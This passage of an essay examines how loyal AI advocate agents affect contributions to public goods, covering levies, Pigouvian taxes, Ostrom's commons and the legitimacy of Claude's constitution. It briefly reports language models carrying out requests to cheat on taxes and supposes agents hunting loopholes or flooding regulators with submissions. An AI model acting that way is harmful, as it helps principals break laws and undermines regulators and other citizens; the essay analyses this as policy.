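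The subtitle of Michigan State University's news article on the study, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), claims that AI agents "override natural human greed". But the study had no human participants, and its mirroring agents didn't override greed so much as make contributing profitable. Adding more agents may not always help. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) uses a different model, in which agents influence their neighbours in a social network, and finds that an intermediate share of agents promotes cooperation best.

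### A levy that makes contributing loyal

A government can get the same result without changing the agents. In the game with 100 people, a person gains 0.95 for each unit she withholds. If the government charges a levy of more than 0.95 per unit withheld, she does better by contributing, whatever the others do. With a levy of 0.90, a lone free rider pays 9 and ends with 50.5, slightly more than the 50 she would have by contributing. With a levy of 1, she pays 10 and ends with 49.5, so her advocate will contribute everything. If all the advocates do the same, the government collects nothing.

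Any levy above 0.95 works here because everyone is alike. Now suppose that some people value keeping a unit more than others do. Each unit contributed is worth 5 to the group, so a person should contribute if she values keeping it at less than 5. The right levy is 4.95, the benefit of each unit to the other 99 people. Someone who values keeping a unit at 3 will then contribute, while someone who values keeping it at 6 will pay the levy instead. With a levy of 1, neither would contribute.

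Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do. The regulator needs to know what the good is worth to everyone, but not how hard it is for each person to contribute, because each person's advocate can compare that burden with the tax.

### Using what the regulator doesn't know

That value is often uncertain, and the people who know most about it may have reasons to mislead the regulator. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a transfer that uses this scattered knowledge without asking anyone to reveal it:

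transfer = (own contribution − average contribution) × price

People who contribute more than average receive money, and those who contribute less have to pay. The regulator publishes in advance a rule that ties the price to a result everyone can observe later. If the result is worse than expected, the price rises.

One of the paper's two applications is company spending on cybersecurity. Suppose the price is 0.1 after a year with few attacks and 0.5 after a year with many. A company that spent €20,000 more than average then receives €2,000 after a year with few attacks and €10,000 after a year with many. If its engineers have noticed signs that attacks will increase, the company has a reason to spend more now, and it doesn't have to tell the regulator why.

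The payments always add up to zero. In the 100-person game, if the price were 1 and one person gave nothing, she would pay 9.9 and the other 99 would receive 0.1 each. She would end with 49.6, less than the 50 she would have by contributing.

Andrei and Garlappi show that such transfers give people the best outcome they can reach without sharing their private information, and a better one than a tax based only on public information. But the scheme is still compulsory regulation. The regulator must observe everyone's contribution, know how contributions affect the result and decide how much society values that result. The proof also assumes that each person is too small to influence the average. People who didn't yet know their own situation would all vote for the scheme, but some might object once they expected to pay more than they received.

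### Capture, borders and enforcement

A regulator that knows the right levy may still set the wrong one because of lobbying. Suppose an exemption is worth €1 million a year to one company and costs a million taxpayers €1 each. The company will lobby hard, but few taxpayers will write a letter to save €1. AI advocates could object on taxpayers' behalf. An objection that uses a hundredth of a cent of computing time is worth sending if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the exemption. But the company can also generate thousands of submissions, and officials may start ignoring all submissions. Krier suggests automated monitoring for regulatory capture, though someone would have to choose and supervise the software.

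Effects that cross borders are a harder problem. A town can't charge upstream landowners outside its borders whose drainage makes its floods worse. A government may also know the right levy and still choose a lower one because most of the benefit goes abroad, as in the climate example with ten countries.

A levy must also be higher if people can evade it. If inspectors catch only half of the units people withhold, the levy in the game with 100 people must be above 1.90 instead of 0.95. Advocates could find loopholes faster than legislators close them, although auditors could use agents too. The levy is harder to evade when the principal owes it, because an operator can copy or rename an agent much more easily than a person can change her legal identity.

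### Commons that users govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that relied on neither a central regulator nor separate private bargains. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who used to fight over the best spots. They agreed to list the spots and draw lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took the wrong spot met the fisher whose turn it was. Enforcement therefore took little extra effort, and the enforcers were protecting their own catch. This avoided much of the second-order free riding that weakens punishment elsewhere.

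Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. Personal advocates would help with some of them more than others:

| Condition | Likely effect of advocates |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | Little, if nobody can be kept out |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Helpful, because advocates can pass on local detail |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | Helpful, because meetings and votes take less time |
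| Monitors who answer to the users | Cheaper monitoring, but the software may serve someone else |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Easy to automate |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Helpful |
| A government that lets users organise | None |
| Small groups joined into larger ones | Helpful, because groups can share information easily |

Krier cites Ostrom alongside Coase to support solving problems from the bottom up. But the communities she studied had binding rules and penalties for breaking them, so they were less voluntary than Coasean bargains. They also mostly managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, where one person's use leaves less for others and the group can often exclude outsiders. They had between 50 and 15,000 people. Hanna's town is within that range and could probably maintain a flood wall this way, particularly if its residents expect to stay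 for decades. The users of a stable climate aren't a bounded group, and most of them will never meet. Small communities can also fail, as did some of the fisheries Ostrom described, including the one at Bodrum.

### Putting the layers together

Krier proposes three layers of constraint, which he compares to nested dolls. The outermost is the law, which forbids any agent to help its principal commit a crime. Within the law, each provider sets its own terms, and users who dislike them can leave. The innermost layer is the individual, whose advocate serves her within the limits set by the law and the provider.

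As Krier describes it, the outer layer mostly forbids crimes, and not contributing to a flood wall isn't a crime. The middle layer can't require contributions for long if users can leave easily. His scheme would therefore do little against free riding unless the outer layer also included levies or other legal duties to contribute. With a levy, advocates could be completely loyal and still pay for the wall.

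The levy would work better if advocates also refused to help people evade it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their principals order them not to. They warn that otherwise people could use agents as "AI henchmen", loyal to their principals but willing to break the law. In Köbis and colleagues' tax experiment, language models often carried out requests to cheat, which a law-following agent would refuse.

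Such an agent could still look for every legal way to pay less. If the levy applied only to people registered in the town, the agent might suggest that Hanna register at her sister's address in another town, if the law allowed that. Developers would also have to decide what an agent should do when a law is unclear, when two countries' laws conflict or when a government uses the law to persecute people. A provider whose agents refused to evade taxes could lose customers to one whose agents didn't, so a rule against evasion probably has to be compulsory. But agreeing that agents should comply with a levy is easier than agreeing on how generous they should be, because legislators have already set the amount.

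### Who chose the constraint

Anthropic gives Claude three tests for whether someone is gaining power legitimately: whether the process is fair, whether others can hold that person to account, and whether it happens openly. These tests are also useful for judging a company that decides how much millions of people contribute to shared goods, because it would have something like the power to tax.

Unlike a council that imposes a flood levy, the Anthropic employees who wrote Claude's constitution were not elected. The philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author. Anthropic has experimented with public input, and its *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) presents 75 principles drawn from the views of about 1,000 Americans. Participants agreed on most statements, though they formed two opinion groups. Most of the principles are general, such as choosing the least dangerous response, so this agreement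 is little evidence of whether people would accept a default that spends their money.

People can contest a levy by voting, protesting or going to court, although these can take years. They have less influence over a developer's rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi would like Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and announce publicly if it overrules either. Users would still have no vote, though they could switch providers. Hanna's neighbours have no control over which advocate she uses, even if its default determines whether they get a wall.

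It also matters whether a user can turn the constraint off. Lawfare notes that the values in Claude's constitution override any other instructions from Anthropic or a user. A duty to contribute written into the constitution would therefore bind people who had never agreed to it. A default that Hanna could turn off would be much easier to justify, though free riders would turn it off too.

Both companies publish their rules, but few users will read such long documents. Anthropic also says it doesn't intend the constitution to be a rigid legal document, so even a careful reader couldn't predict every decision. A short notice would be more useful. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes a revised usage policy, effective 12 November 2026. For decisions about people's finances or legal rights, the policy requires qualified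 human oversight, and those who use Claude must tell the people affected. A provider could similarly tell Hanna that her advocate will pledge up to €50 a year to local projects unless she objects. If most residents objected, the council could still propose a levy and let them vote on it.
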